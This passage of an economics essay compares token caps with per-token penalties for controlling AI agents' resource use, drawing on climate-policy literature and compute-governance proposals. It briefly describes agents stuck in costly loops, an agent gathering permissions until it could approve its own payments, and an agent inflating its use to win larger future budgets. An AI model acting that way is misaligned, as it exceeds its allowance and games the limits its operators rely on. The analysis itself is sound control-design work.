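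The worst case requires harm to be concentrated in the heaviest users. Kang cites evidence that harms often are concentrated: 8 percent of American drinkers account for 51 percent of drinks, and a minority of cars produce much of the exhaust pollution. But the worst case may still be too extreme, because an operator may know that harm stays within a certain range. Kang shows that, with such bounds, a two-tier subsidy replaces the pure quantity limit for beneficial goods. The same reasoning gives a two-tier charge for harmful goods. If marginal harm averages 36 cents per thousand tokens and is always between 30 and 42 cents, the operator can charge 30 cents per thousand for the first 32 thousand tokens and 42 cents per thousand after that. The agent then uses 34 thousand tokens on a rewarding task and 30 thousand on a less rewarding one, which are the best amounts if the rewarding tasks do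 the most harm.

### Hard tasks and runaway loops

Token use keeps rising whether an agent is working on a hard task that merits more tokens or is stuck in a loop that merits none, so a token meter can't separate the two cases. In either case, the agent may predict that its next attempt will succeed. If the agent rates a loop as a valuable task, the operator can count the value that never arrives as part of the harm. This makes the covariance more positive, because the runs the agent rates as most worth continuing include the ones that waste the most.

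Suppose some of the tasks that seem to the agent to have θ = +10 are actually loops, in which tokens after the first 32 thousand achieve nothing. With d at 0.5, the penalty of 36 cents lets the agent use another 5 thousand tokens on both real hard tasks and loops. These tokens do $1.86 of harm in either case, but they are worth $2.05 on a real hard task and nothing in a loop. The cap of 32 thousand tokens does better than the penalty if loops make up more than about 18 percent of the runs that seem to have θ = +10, or one in eleven of all runs.

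Evidence from actual agents doesn't settle whether the runs that gain most also do most harm. The accuracy threshold that Wan and colleagues found shows that high resource use can mean a problem needed it, while the runaway ledger agent shows that it can also mean nothing is working. But Wan and colleagues didn't measure damage, and the ledger case became known because of its damage. An operator that collected only cases like that one would conclude that long runs are harmful, even if thousands of others had gone well.

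### What the operator would have to measure

To detect the covariance, the operator needs to know whether another thousand tokens does more harm on the runs where it would add more value. Comparing total tokens with total damage would not show this, because a long run usually does more harm than a short one even when every token is equally harmful.

The operator could find out by choosing some capped runs at random and letting them continue for another thousand tokens. It would score the improvement in the work and add up the harm, including delays to other users and the cost of undoing mistakes. In the example with a covariance of 60, the additional tokens would produce about 45 cents of value and 42 cents of harm on half the runs, and about 25 cents of value and 30 cents of harm on the rest. Multiplying each run's deviations from average value and average harm, then averaging the products,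 gives 60.

An operator that already uses a penalty can check how marginal harm changes with use at the points where runs stop. In the same example, marginal harm is 27.5 cents on runs that stop at 27 thousand tokens and 44.5 cents on runs that stop at 37 thousand, so it rises by 1.7 cents per thousand tokens across runs. Within a single run it rises by only 0.5 cents per thousand. The penalty is better than a cap only if the slope across runs is below (b + d)/2, which is 1.25 here.

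Rare accidents make all these estimates unreliable. Suppose one run in 2,000, always a rewarding one, has marginal harm $100 per thousand tokens above average. The penalty lets the agent use 5 thousand more tokens on that run than the cap would, which adds $500 of harm, or 25 cents per task averaged over all runs. If harm is otherwise unrelated to value, that turns a Δ of 18.75 cents into −6.25 cents. A trial of 200 runs would have about a 90 percent chance of including no such accident, in which case the operator would conclude that the penalty was better.

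Instead of estimating the correlation, the operator can sometimes remove it by setting separate limits based on something it knows before the run starts, such as the time of day or which systems the agent can change. Suppose marginal harm is 6 cents above average at peak hours and 6 cents below at other times, and that 90 percent of peak runs but only 10 percent of the others have θ = +10. The covariance is 48, and a single cap is better than a single penalty by 5.25 cents. If the operator sets separate limits for the two periods, harm no longer varies with value within either period, and a pair of penalties is better than a pair of caps by 6.75 cents.

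## Harm that jumps at a threshold

The examples so far assume that marginal harm changes gradually with use. But sometimes use does almost no harm up to a certain point and a great deal beyond it, and the case for a cap is strongest then. Weitzman gave the example of a river with just enough pollution to make it unfit for swimming. Near that point, a little more or less pollution makes a large difference, much larger than in a river that is already filthy or still very clean.

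Weitzman also imagined an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a fixed number of planes would be inefficient, because some could spare planes more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would avoid this but leave the number of flights uncertain. Too few planes would be disastrous and extra planes would be useless, so Weitzman preferred the order despite its inefficiency. He thought factories often face the same problem. If a plant runs short of a specialized ball bearing, machines and workers stand idle at every later stage of production, while surplus bearings only take up storage.

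### A threshold at a known point

Suppose the agent shares a daily allowance of 60 thousand tokens with an urgent job that runs in the evening. The job needs 20 thousand tokens, and the company loses $14.40 if the job can't finish. The agent's first 40 thousand tokens do no harm, but going past that point costs the company $14.40.

In the standing example, a cap of 40 thousand tokens is exactly right for every task. Without a cap, the agent would use 55 thousand tokens if θ is +10 and 45 thousand if θ is −10. The extra tokens would be worth at most $2.25, far less than the loss they would cause.

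A penalty has to be 30 cents per thousand tokens to stop the agent at 40 thousand on the more rewarding task. On the less rewarding task, the same penalty stops it at 30 thousand, so the agent gives up 10 thousand harmless tokens worth $2.00. The penalty is therefore worse than the cap by an average of $1.00 per task. Thomas Sterner describes the same problem with pollution taxes, which are hard to set at the right level and keep pushing firms to cut pollution that is already below the threshold. The penalty also leaves no margin for surprises. If θ were +12 on some task, the agent would use 41 thousand tokens and the evening job would fail.

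### A threshold at an unknown point

Now suppose the operator doesn't know how much the evening job will need. Any amount from zero to 40 thousand tokens is equally likely, so the agent's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60 thousand. Within that range, each additional thousand tokens has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing the threshold, so the expected harm from each thousand is $14.40 divided by 40, or 36 cents.

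The harm on any one day still jumps, but expected marginal harm is flat. This is the earlier case of d = 0, in which a 36-cent penalty produces the best use on every task, either 37 or 27 thousand tokens, and Δ is 25 cents. The cap of 32 thousand tokens doesn't even prevent more accidents than the penalty, because the agent crosses the threshold on 30 percent of days under the cap. Under the penalty, it crosses on 42.5 percent of days with a more rewarding task and 17.5 percent of other days, which also averages 30 percent.

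In general, if L is the loss and f(q) is the probability density of the threshold, then

expected marginal harm = L f(q)

d = L f′(q)

The slope depends on how quickly the probability density changes as use grows. A cap works well when the operator knows roughly where the threshold is, because the density then rises sharply at the edge of a narrow range. In the table, the loss stays at $14.40 while the range narrows around 40 thousand tokens.

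| Possible location of the threshold (thousands) | Expected marginal harm in that range (cents) | Best cap (thousands) | Best penalty (cents) | Δ (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 25 |
| 25 to 55 | 48 | 26 | 40 | 9 |
| 30 to 50 | 72 | 30 | 36 | −151 |
| 35 to 45 | 144 | 35 | 40 | −150 |
| Exactly 40 | – | 40 | 30 | −100 |

A cap and a penalty perform equally well when the range of possible thresholds is about 29 thousand tokens wide. If the threshold lies between 30 and 50 thousand tokens, a cap of 30 thousand avoids all the risk with little loss. Under the best penalty, the agent uses 37 thousand tokens on the more rewarding task, with a 35 percent chance of an accident, because a higher penalty would restrict token use on the less rewarding task too much.

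The size of the loss also matters. If the threshold may be anywhere from 20 to 60 thousand tokens, the cap is better again when the loss is above $24. The operator then wants the agent to stay close to 20 thousand tokens, the largest amount that is certainly safe, and the expected harm curve has a sharp corner there. With a loss of $144, a cap of 20 thousand tokens is better than the best penalty by $3.00 per task.

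Often no amount of use is certain to be safe, and using less only lowers the risk. Suppose each additional thousand tokens raises expected marginal harm by a fixed percentage. The slope d is then that percentage of marginal harm. If marginal harm is 36 cents where the agent stops and b is 2, the slope rule favors the cap when the percentage is above about 5.6. An operator therefore needs to know how fast the risk grows, not only that the worst outcome is terrible.

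### How steep climate damage has to be

Climate economists faced the same issue. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, simulated a world economy with uncertain growth, abatement costs and climate damage. The best carbon tax produced $337 billion of net benefits, compared with $69 billion for the best permit system. The model assumed that damage rises smoothly with temperature. Pizer acknowledged that a threshold would make the damage curve steeper, but added that uncertainty about its location would tend to smooth the curve.

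*Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer 2003) examined how steeply damage has to rise with warming before permits do better than a tax. In its model, damage depends on warming raised to a power. Three degrees of warming costs 1.3 percent of world output whether the power is 2 or 6, but six degrees costs 4.9 percent with a power of 2 and 45.4 percent with a power of 6. The tax did better at powers below 6, the two policies tied at 6, and permits did better at higher powers.

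When damage rises with the 12th power of warming, warming does little damage below three degrees and destroys the economy above four. The best tax and the best permit system each produced a gain of about $34 trillion by preventing that outcome. Permits were better by more than $600 billion, but this was less than 2 percent of the gain. Their advantage never exceeded 10 percent at any power Pizer tried. With smooth damage, by contrast, choosing permits instead of a tax gave up more than 80 percent of the possible gain.

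The difference is small partly because almost any adequate policy is valuable when the alternative is a catastrophe. The agent with a known threshold at 40 thousand tokens shows the same pattern. Compared with no limit, the cap raises net benefit by $13.15 per task, and the penalty raises it by $12.15. If the loss is $144 instead of $14.40, both gains are about ten times as large, but the penalty is still only $1.00 worse than the cap.

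This reasoning works only if some penalty is high enough to prevent every accident. Pizer's simulation had a finite number of possible futures, so such a tax existed, but Pizer noted that it might not exist in reality. If one in a hundred of the agent's tasks had θ = +30, the 30-cent penalty would let it use 50 thousand tokens on that task. A $144 loss would then add $1.44 of expected harm per task.

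The other reason is that permits limit emissions rather than temperature, which causes the damage. In Pizer's model, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide could warm the planet by anywhere from 1.5 to 4.4 degrees. A permit system has to be strict enough for the most sensitive climate, so it cuts emissions too much in most other cases, just as a high tax does.

A cap on tokens has this weakness whenever something other than token use causes the harm. Suppose an agent does serious damage if it changes more than 20 live records, and each change takes between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The operator knows the exact threshold in records, but in tokens it could be anywhere from 20,000 to 60,000. If every value in that range is equally likely, the penalty is again better than a cap on tokens. The operator would do better to cap the number of records.

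Pizer's simulations also assumed that the threshold was known to lie at three degrees of warming, which favored permits. When Pizer let the threshold vary in a separate calculation, with a standard deviation of three degrees, the expected damage curve looked much like the smooth one that had favored a tax.

### Fat tails and irreversible harm

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that extreme outcomes deserve more weight than standard analyses give them. Too little is known to put narrow limits on how bad a climate catastrophe might be. This uncertainty produces a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse, so the worst outcomes can dominate the expected loss.

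The effect of the fat tail on the choice between a penalty and a cap depends on whether it describes the size of the loss or the location of the threshold. A fat tail in the size of the loss raises the expected loss, which calls for a stricter limit of either kind and can also change which limit is better. Suppose the threshold may be anywhere from 20 to 60 thousand tokens, and there is one chance in a thousand that crossing it costs $10,000 instead of $14.40. The expected loss rises to $24.39, just enough to make the cap better. If the fat tail describes the location of the threshold, the probability density in the tail changes slowly with use, so expected marginal harm is nearly flat there, which favors a penalty.

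These calculations assume that the operator can put a probability on each outcome. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, instead considers many possible probability distributions for costs and damage, and judges each policy by its worst expected total cost. This makes the comparison more favorable to quantities, as Kang's worst-case analysis also did. If an operator knows only that the threshold is between 20 and 60 thousand tokens, preparing for the worst means acting as if it were at 20 thousand. In the worst case, a cap at that level is better than the best penalty by $3.00 per task. If every location is in fact equally likely, the same cap is worse than setting a penalty of 36 cents by $1.69 per task.

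Some catastrophes are also irreversible. The Center for Global Development points out that the usual argument for a carbon tax holds only if the climate doesn't shift abruptly and irreversibly. With such shifts, even a small error in the quantity of emissions could be very harmful. Like a fat tail, irreversibility raises the expected loss, but it doesn't always require a cap. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a technology such as AI one sector at a time. A disaster may reveal that the technology is harmful, and some sectors may then be unable to stop using it. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, which separate taxes for each sector can achieve. If a government can't set separate taxes, it may help to temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

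A polluter's decisions can also be irreversible, as when a firm builds a plant that it can't convert. Baldursson et al. (2004) find that this makes taxes more attractive relative to tradable quotas, although the policy implications are almost the same as in a simpler model.

### Hard limits on computing power for AI development

Proposals to slow the development of AI raise the same choice on a larger scale. The government has the operator's role, the developer has the agent's, and the resource is the computing power used to build new systems. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Felipe Calero recommends a hard cap on the computing power each company can use for research in a year. Final training runs account for only about a tenth of this total, and Calero thinks most improvements in algorithms come from the rest.

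The cap is for risks that might arrive suddenly, such as misaligned systems or catastrophic misuse. For harms that grow more smoothly and that society needs time to adapt to, Calero proposes a progressive tax on research computing below the cap. A separate tax on the use of powerful systems would slow job losses if those systems replaced workers.

This division follows from how the harm changes with resource use. Calero adds that a government would find it difficult to calculate the tax needed to prevent training runs above a certain size. A tax lets the most valuable work continue, which is an advantage unless the companies willing to pay the most also create the most risk. That positive covariance between willingness to pay and risk also favored a cap in the payment-system example.

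Calero also acknowledges that nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin. If the range of possible thresholds is wide, expected harm rises smoothly even though the catastrophe itself would be sudden. Suddenness alone then doesn't justify a cap, but the size of the possible loss may, provided that some level of computing power is known to be safe. The amounts companies have already used are a rough guide, since they haven't caused a catastrophe. If no further risk were worth taking, the right cap would be the level already reached.

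But Calero wants development to continue slowly, so the cap has to allow some progress into the range where the threshold might lie. Within that range, the cap is meant to slow progress so that tests can detect dangerous capabilities as they emerge. This is a better argument for a cap than the suddenness of the harm alone, because good tests would narrow the range. The argument depends on the tests detecting danger before a company crosses the threshold.

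A level of computing power that was safe last year may not stay safe. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) support limits on computing power because it is an objective, though indirect, measure of risk. They warn that better algorithms will let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power, so any fixed limit will become outdated. They suggest using broad tests of capability to recalibrate the limit, with a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. As with carbon permits, a cap on computing power can control the quantity exactly and still leave the harm uncertain.

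Anthony Aguirre's argument for hard limits depends less on whether harm jumps at a threshold. In *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that an international limit has to be hard and unambiguous so that rival countries can verify and enforce it. He proposes initial limits of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for the total computation behind any AI output and 10²⁰ operations per second for a running system. Only a few companies make or operate enough advanced chips to matter, and the chips could include meters and locks. Aguirre accepts that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms might eventually require lower limits or make computation a poor measure.

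A cap may be easier to enforce than a tax however steeply harm rises, so this argument holds even if the threshold is uncertain. Weitzman recognized in 1974 that a price is at a serious disadvantage when a regulator can easily check whether a firm has met a standard but can't easily measure how much it pollutes. However, Aguirre's plan also requires developers to report the total computation for every model above 10²⁵ operations. A government could use the same reports to collect a tax, so the cap loses much of its measurement advantage.

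A tax would let a company exceed the safe amount if it was willing to pay. This is a serious weakness if the threshold is known and crossing it would be catastrophic, because a single company that values further computation more than the government expected could cause the whole loss. If the threshold's location is very uncertain and the loss is moderate, a fixed limit is better only if its easier enforcement is worth more than the penalty's advantage. That advantage was 25 cents per task for the agent whose threshold could be anywhere from 20 to 60 thousand tokens.

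## Harm that builds up, and limits revised over time

A limit on computing power can become outdated because harm and value change while the limit stays in force. Time also matters because some harm outlasts the run that caused it. In most of the examples so far, harm depended only on what the agent used in one run. Economists call this flow harm, and an agent does it when it slows down other users for an hour. Stock harm depends on an accumulated total, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, to which each year's emissions add a little. An agent does stock harm when it leaves behind open accounts, temporary files and scheduled jobs, and later runs add more.

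### Why a large stock favors a penalty

Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's model to stock harm. Let s be the share of the stock that remains from one period to the next, so that

new stock = s × old stock + q

In the agent's terms, their formula for the penalty's advantage is

Δ = σ²(b − dPC)/(2b²)

P = 1/(1 − s²(1 + g)/(1 + r))

The term d is how fast marginal harm in a single period rises with the stock, g is the rate at which d grows, and r is the discount rate. The persistence factor P adds up the effects on later periods. The correlation factor C is above 1 if high-value periods tend to follow one another, because the extra use under a penalty then accumulates instead of canceling out. For flow harm, s is zero, both factors equal 1, and the formula reduces to Weitzman's.

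Both factors weaken the case for the penalty, but d is usually so small for a large stock that they hardly matter. With Newell and Pizer's figures for carbon dioxide, P is about 25, while the slope of marginal abatement cost is about 180,000 times d. They estimate that the best permit system would produce $225 million of net benefits in its first year and that a tax would produce $520 million more. Over 40 years, the tax's advantage is $35 billion. For the two policies to produce equal net benefits, the marginal damage curve would have to be 7,300 times as steep over one year and 360 times as steep over 40 years.

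Suppose an agent leaves residue in proportion to the tokens it uses, and the marginal harm is proportional to the stock of residue. In each row of the table, the residue from another thousand tokens does 36 cents of harm in total before it disappears, so the best average use is still 32 thousand tokens. The rows differ only in how quickly the company clears the residue.

| Residue cleared after each run | Average stock (residue of how many thousand tokens) | dP (cents) | Δ per run (cents) |
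|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 1.125 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 320 | 0.059 | 24.3 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 0.006 | 24.9 |

When the stock is a hundred times as large as one run's addition, using 5 thousand tokens more or less barely changes marginal harm, and a penalty of 36 cents is almost exactly right on every task. This assumes that θ in one run is unrelated to θ in the next. If nine runs in ten have the same θ as the run before, C in the last row is about 8.6, but Δ falls only to 24.4 cents.

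The cap is better only if a large stock is extremely harmful. If 10 percent of the residue is cleared after each run, the cap is better when d is 0.5. At that value and the same average stock, another thousand tokens would do $16 of harm, while no thousand tokens is worth much more than a dollar to the agent. The operator would then do best to cut average use to about 2 thousand tokens per run instead of 32 thousand. Newell and Pizer found the same link between the kind of limit and its strictness. With their main estimates for climate change, damage steep enough to favor permits would also justify ending emissions almost at once. Across a wide range of other assumptions, a tax is better whenever the best cut in emissions is below about 40 percent.

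They make an exception for stocks smaller than about twenty years of emissions. A newly deployed agent would often fall under this exception. Its first few runs can double or triple the stock, so marginal harm may rise quickly.

When a stock builds up toward a threshold, Newell and Pizer suggest using a price while the threshold is far off and a quantity limit once it is near, because decay and discounting reduce the effect of today's errors on a distant threshold. Suppose an agent gains two access permissions per run, nobody revokes them, and with 100 permissions it could approve its own payments. No single run looks dangerous, but a cap of two permissions per run would still let the agent reach 100 after 50 runs, so the operator needs a cap on the total it holds. The same applies to money or computing power the agent keeps between runs. If the operator revokes the permissions after each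 run, nothing accumulates and a limit per run is enough.

### How often the operator revises the limit

Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, studied how the choice between a tax and a quota depends on the time between decisions. Under a tax, firms gain from adjusting their emissions to their costs, and this gain grows in proportion to the time between decisions. But the variance that a cost shock adds to the pollution stock grows with the square of that time, so a tax is always better when the time is short enough, although its advantage shrinks toward zero as the time gets shorter.

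In Hoel and Karp's calculations for greenhouse gases, permits are better than a tax only if the ratio of the damage slope to the abatement cost slope exceeds a critical value. If the regulator sets the whole path of policy in advance, that value is 0.04 for one-year periods and 0.004 for ten-year periods. If the regulator can revise the policy each period, the values rise to 0.5 and 0.009. Their highest estimate of the actual ratio is 0.00002, so the tax is better in every case. Revision helps only the tax in their model, because under permits the stock develops exactly as planned and the regulator learns nothing new by observing it. In *Taxes and Quotas for a Stock Pollutant with Multiplicative Uncertainty* (2000), they found that the tax's advantage is much greater when the regulator is unsure of the slope of abatement costs rather than their level.

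Firms and regulators change their decisions equally often in this model, but an AI agent acts much faster than a person can revise its limits. The ledger agent that ran up a $50,000 bill made more than four paid calls per second, so even an operator that checked every hour would have been too late.

Suppose the operator revises a limit after every N runs, and harm depends on the total use over those runs. If θ is the same on all of them, the penalty's error is also the same each time, and

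Δ per run = σ²(b − Nd)/(2b²)

When d is 0.02, the penalty is better than the cap for up to 100 runs between revisions. An agent that starts a run every minute passes 100 runs in less than two hours. If the operator waits 1,000 runs before revising, the cap is better by $2.25 per run, because total use under the penalty ends up 5 million tokens above or below the plan. If θ instead varies independently from run to run, most of the errors cancel and the penalty is better by about 25 cents per run, however long the operator waits.

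An operator that can't review a penalty often should therefore worry mainly about mistakes that persist, such as a penalty still based on last month's tasks. Software could revise the penalty far more often than a person could, as CLAUSE does with its resource prices during training.

### When a change in value lasts

Hoel and Karp assumed that cost shocks don't last. Newell and Pizer allowed lasting shocks but had the regulator set its policy in advance. Karp and Traeger (2018) dropped both assumptions in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, and this produced the correlation described earlier between the costs and benefits of cutting emissions.

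A lasting shock therefore moves both curves in the same direction. If marginal harm shifts by φ cents when marginal value shifts by one cent, the penalty is better only if

d/b < 1 − 2φ

This is the earlier covariance rule with a covariance of φσ². Here the covariance comes from the accumulation, so it arises even if nothing else links harm to value. When φ is above one half, the cap is better even if the harm curve is flat.

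Slow adoption makes φ larger. If only a few firms use a new technology at first, abatement costs fall a little today and much more later, so damage shifts a lot compared with today's costs. In Karp and Traeger's baseline, which discounts the future at 1.5 percent a year, permits are better if firms adopt less than 30 percent of an innovation within five years. Karp and Traeger estimate that adoption is also about 30 percent, so permits and taxes perform nearly equally. If damage rises more sharply with temperature, permits are better at any adoption rate below 80 percent. With a discount rate of 0.5 percent, permits are better in all four of their climate scenarios. They don't conclude that permits are always better, but their results show that Newell and Pizer's very large margins depend on how the model treats shocks and revisions.

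A lasting change can affect an agent in the same way. Suppose a company connects its agent to better tools, so that tokens become more valuable on this run and all later ones. Later runs will use more tokens and leave more residue, which will make the residue from today's run more harmful. For the agent whose company clears 1 percent of the residue per run and whose operator revises the limit after every run, Karp and Traeger's formulas give a φ of about 0.2, which reduces Δ from 25 to 15 cents. If only a third of the improvement takes effect on the first run, φ is about 0.6 and the cap is better by 5 cents.

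### Limits per step, per run and over many runs

A cap can also apply to several periods together. Some carbon markets let firms bank permits, or save them for later years, and a few let firms borrow permits from future years. An operator can likewise let an agent carry unused tokens forward or use part of the next run's budget early.

In the standing example, banking and borrowing turn two separate caps of 32 thousand tokens into one pool of 64 thousand. Weitzman showed in 2018 that in a simple two-period model either a fixed price or a fixed quantity is better than banking and borrowing, even though the firm knows its costs in both periods from the start.

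| θ on the two runs | Use under separate caps (thousands) | Use under pooled cap (thousands) | Use under penalty (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −10 | 32 and 32 | 37 and 27 | 37 and 27 |
| +10 and +10 | 32 and 32 | 32 and 32 | 37 and 37 |
| −10 and −10 | 32 and 32 | 32 and 32 | 27 and 27 |

The pool works like a penalty when the runs differ and like separate caps when they don't, so its expected result falls between the two. If the runs are independent and d is 0.5, the pool is 18.75 cents better than separate caps over the two runs, and the penalty is 37.5 cents better. If d is 8, the pool is 75 cents worse than separate caps, and the penalty is $1.50 worse. Weitzman suggests that banking and borrowing may still be a reasonable compromise for a regulator that doesn't know which curve is steeper.

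This ranking assumes that use in each period causes its own harm. Weitzman notes that if harm depends on the combined total, pooling the caps is always better than keeping them separate, because the total stays the same and is used where it is worth most. An operator can use this distinction to choose between limiting an agent per step and per run. If the harm is the token bill, the operator should cap the run and let the agent use more tokens on its hardest steps. If the harm is crowding on a shared machine and rises steeply with use at any one moment, a limit per step or per minute is better. A limit per minute would not have stopped the ledger agent, but it would have spread the same calls over more time and given someone a chance to notice.

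Weitzman's firm also uses its savings well, but a faulty agent may not. Twenty easy runs of 27 thousand tokens each, under a cap of 32 thousand, leave 100 thousand tokens unused. If the operator carries all of them forward, the next run can use 132 thousand, and that run may get stuck in a loop. The operator could limit the balance carried forward to a few thousand tokens and still allow for somewhat harder tasks.

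Pizer and Prest (2020), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, study policies that firms expect the government to revise, when firms can trade permits across time. The price of a permit today then depends on the revision that firms expect, which can give quantities an advantage over prices. Suppose harm is 36 cents per thousand tokens at any level of use, but an agent discovers that computing capacity will be scarce and that harm has risen to 42 cents for this run and the next. If the agent expects the operator to reduce the next budget until another thousand tokens is worth 42 cents, it should save tokens for the next run and stop at 29 thousand, which is the right amount. Under a penalty still set at 36 cents, it would use 32 thousand.

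This works only if the agent predicts the revision correctly and cares about the next run. Weitzman considered the corresponding assumption about firms and governments much stronger than his own. Hoel and Karp assume that each firm is too small to affect future policy, which isn't true of a single agent with its own operator. If the operator bases each budget on past use, an agent that cares about later runs can gain by using tokens it doesn't need.

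Expected future limits also affect work that pays off later. In Baldursson and von der Fehr's model, some firms can adjust their pollution freely, while others have to install equipment they can't resell. Under permits, the second group invests less at first, because the permit price may fall and make the equipment unnecessary. A tax keeps the reward for investing constant. However, with a 5 percent discount rate, irreversible investment raises the slope ratio at which the two policies perform equally well only from 1 to about 1.02.

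An agent makes a similar investment when it uses tokens to build an index that will save 4,000 tokens on each later run. Under a penalty of 36 cents per thousand tokens, the savings are worth $1.44 per run. Under a cap, their value depends on what the agent could do with the extra tokens, which varies by task.

### Dollar caps when computing gets cheaper

Many operators set caps in dollars, and the amount of work a dollar buys is rising fast. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate also depends on the task. The 2025 paper cites an earlier estimate that costs fall 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics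 problems but only about threefold on a harder set.

Suppose tokens cost 1 cent per thousand and the operator limits the agent to 32 cents per run. At first this is the same as a cap of 32 thousand tokens. If the token price falls steadily by a factor of 13 a year, the spending limit allows 50 thousand tokens after about nine weeks. The agent would stop there anyway on an average task, so the limit no longer affects that task. After a year it allows 416 thousand tokens. If the price instead falls by a factor of five a year, the limit stops affecting the average task after about 14 weeks.

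The dollar cap still limits the bill, so an operator worried only about spending has no reason to tighten it. If the harm comes from crowding, leftover accounts or unnecessary changes to live systems, the operator would have to cut the cap by about 19 percent a month to hold use at 32 thousand tokens. A penalty fixed at 36 cents per thousand tokens avoids this problem, but one equal to the purchase price weakens as tokens get cheaper, which is right only if the bill is the only harm.

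A cap in tokens avoids the problem if tokens get cheaper, but not if newer models solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. The agent can then do more work, and perhaps more damage, within the same cap. Limits on computing power loosen too. According to Jason Li of Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

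An operator can revise such caps by formula instead of waiting for a review. Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, analyze quantity limits that move in proportion to an index such as economic output. An operator could index a dollar cap to the current price of tokens, so that it always covers 32 thousand tokens. This adjusts for falling token prices but not for changes in what a model can do with the tokens.

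The cap in *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2025) instead responds to the market price of permits, which reflects what firms know about their own costs. A single agent has no permit market, but its operator can estimate the shadow price from the same trial of extended runs that would reveal the covariance. The cap is too tight if the shadow price has risen above marginal harm, and too loose if it has fallen below.

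## Many agents: separate caps, shared caps and trading

An operator that runs many agents can give each agent its own cap or charge them all the same penalty. It can also use a tradable cap, which isn't possible with a single agent. This limits the agents' combined use and lets them trade tokens within that limit, so that tokens move to the agents that gain most from them.

Weitzman compared a common price with separate quantities for many producers. Under a common penalty, all agents stop at the point where another thousand tokens would be worth the same amount to each of them, so moving tokens between agents could not raise their total value. Separate caps set in advance can't achieve this. One agent may reach its cap when another thousand tokens would be worth 46 cents, while a second agent uses tokens worth only 26 cents per thousand.

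### Ten agents under one penalty

Suppose ten agents split the work in the standing example. Each has its own θ, which is +10 or −10 at even odds and independent of the others. The fleet's combined marginal value still has a slope b of 2. Each agent's curve is ten times as steep, falling by 20 cents per thousand tokens, because it has only a tenth of the work. The best separate caps are 3,200 tokens each, or 32 thousand in total. Marginal harm depends on the total and rises steeply, with a slope d of 8. For a single agent with these slopes, a cap was better than a penalty by 75 cents.

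Under a penalty of 36 cents per thousand tokens, each agent uses 3,700 or 2,700 tokens. Compared with a fixed 3,200, this is worth

10 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5²/2 = 2.5 cents

per agent, or 25 cents for the fleet. A single agent gained the same amount from adjusting its use.

The loss from harm is much smaller than for one agent, because the ten deviations mostly cancel. Each agent's use has a variance of 0.25 (in thousands of tokens, squared), so the total has a variance of 2.5. The expected loss is ½ × 8 × 2.5 = 10 cents, compared with $1.00 for the single agent. The penalty therefore beats separate caps by 25 − 10 = 15 cents.

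In the agent's terms, Weitzman's general formula for n similar producers is

Δ = σ²{b − d[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]}/(2b²)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' shocks. The term in square brackets is the variance of the average shock as a fraction of the variance of one agent's shock. It equals 1/n if the shocks are independent. If they are identical, it equals 1 and the formula reduces to the single-agent one.

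With independent shocks, the penalty is better than separate caps if n is larger than d/b, which is 4 here. With only three agents, separate caps would be better by 8.3 cents. Weitzman gave the example of sulfur dioxide, where the case for a price is stronger if the pollution comes from three kinds of plant with independent technologies than if it comes from one large source. He warned that this advantage may not be enough, since a price divides the work efficiently but can still produce the wrong total.

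### Fixing the total and trading the parts

The operator can keep most of the 25-cent gain and avoid the 10-cent loss by capping total use at 32 thousand tokens and letting the agents trade. Suppose seven agents have θ = +10 and three have θ = −10. With a 36-cent penalty, they would use 34 thousand tokens in total. Under the shared cap, the price rises to 40 cents, the seven agents use 3,500 tokens each and the other three use 2,500 each. This is 21 cents better than separate caps. The penalty is only 9 cents better than separate caps, because the extra 2 thousand tokens do too much harm.

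On average, the gain from trading is

σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n)/(2b) = 100 × 0.9/4 = 22.5 cents

The shared cap is therefore better than the penalty by 7.5 cents. It can't do worse than separate caps with the same total if harm depends only on that total and the agents trade well.

In a footnote, Weitzman credited this arrangement to Dales and called it even better in theory than separate quotas. He added that it turns many producers back into one, so the regulator still has to choose between fixing the total and fixing the price. For the operator, the penalty's advantage over a shared cap is the single-agent Δ multiplied by the term in square brackets. In the example this is −75 × 0.1, or −7.5 cents. If d were 0.5, it would be 18.75 × 0.1, and the penalty would be better by about 1.9 cents. The choice between a penalty and a shared cap therefore still depends on the slope rule, however many agents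 there are.

As the shocks become more correlated, the agents have less to trade and their deviations under a penalty cancel less.

| Correlation between shocks (ρ) | Penalty compared with separate caps (cents) | Shared cap compared with separate caps (cents) | Shared cap compared with penalty (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | +22.5 | +7.5 |
| 1/6 | 0 | +18.75 | +18.75 |
| 0.5 | −30 | +11.25 | +41.25 |
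| 1 | −75 | 0 | +75 |

Weitzman expected the shocks of producers with similar technology to have a correlation near one. The shocks of ten copies of the same model aren't necessarily that correlated, because θ depends on the task as well as the agent. If the copies work on unrelated tasks, their shocks may be nearly independent. But if a software update breaks something all ten rely on, they all need more tokens on the same day.

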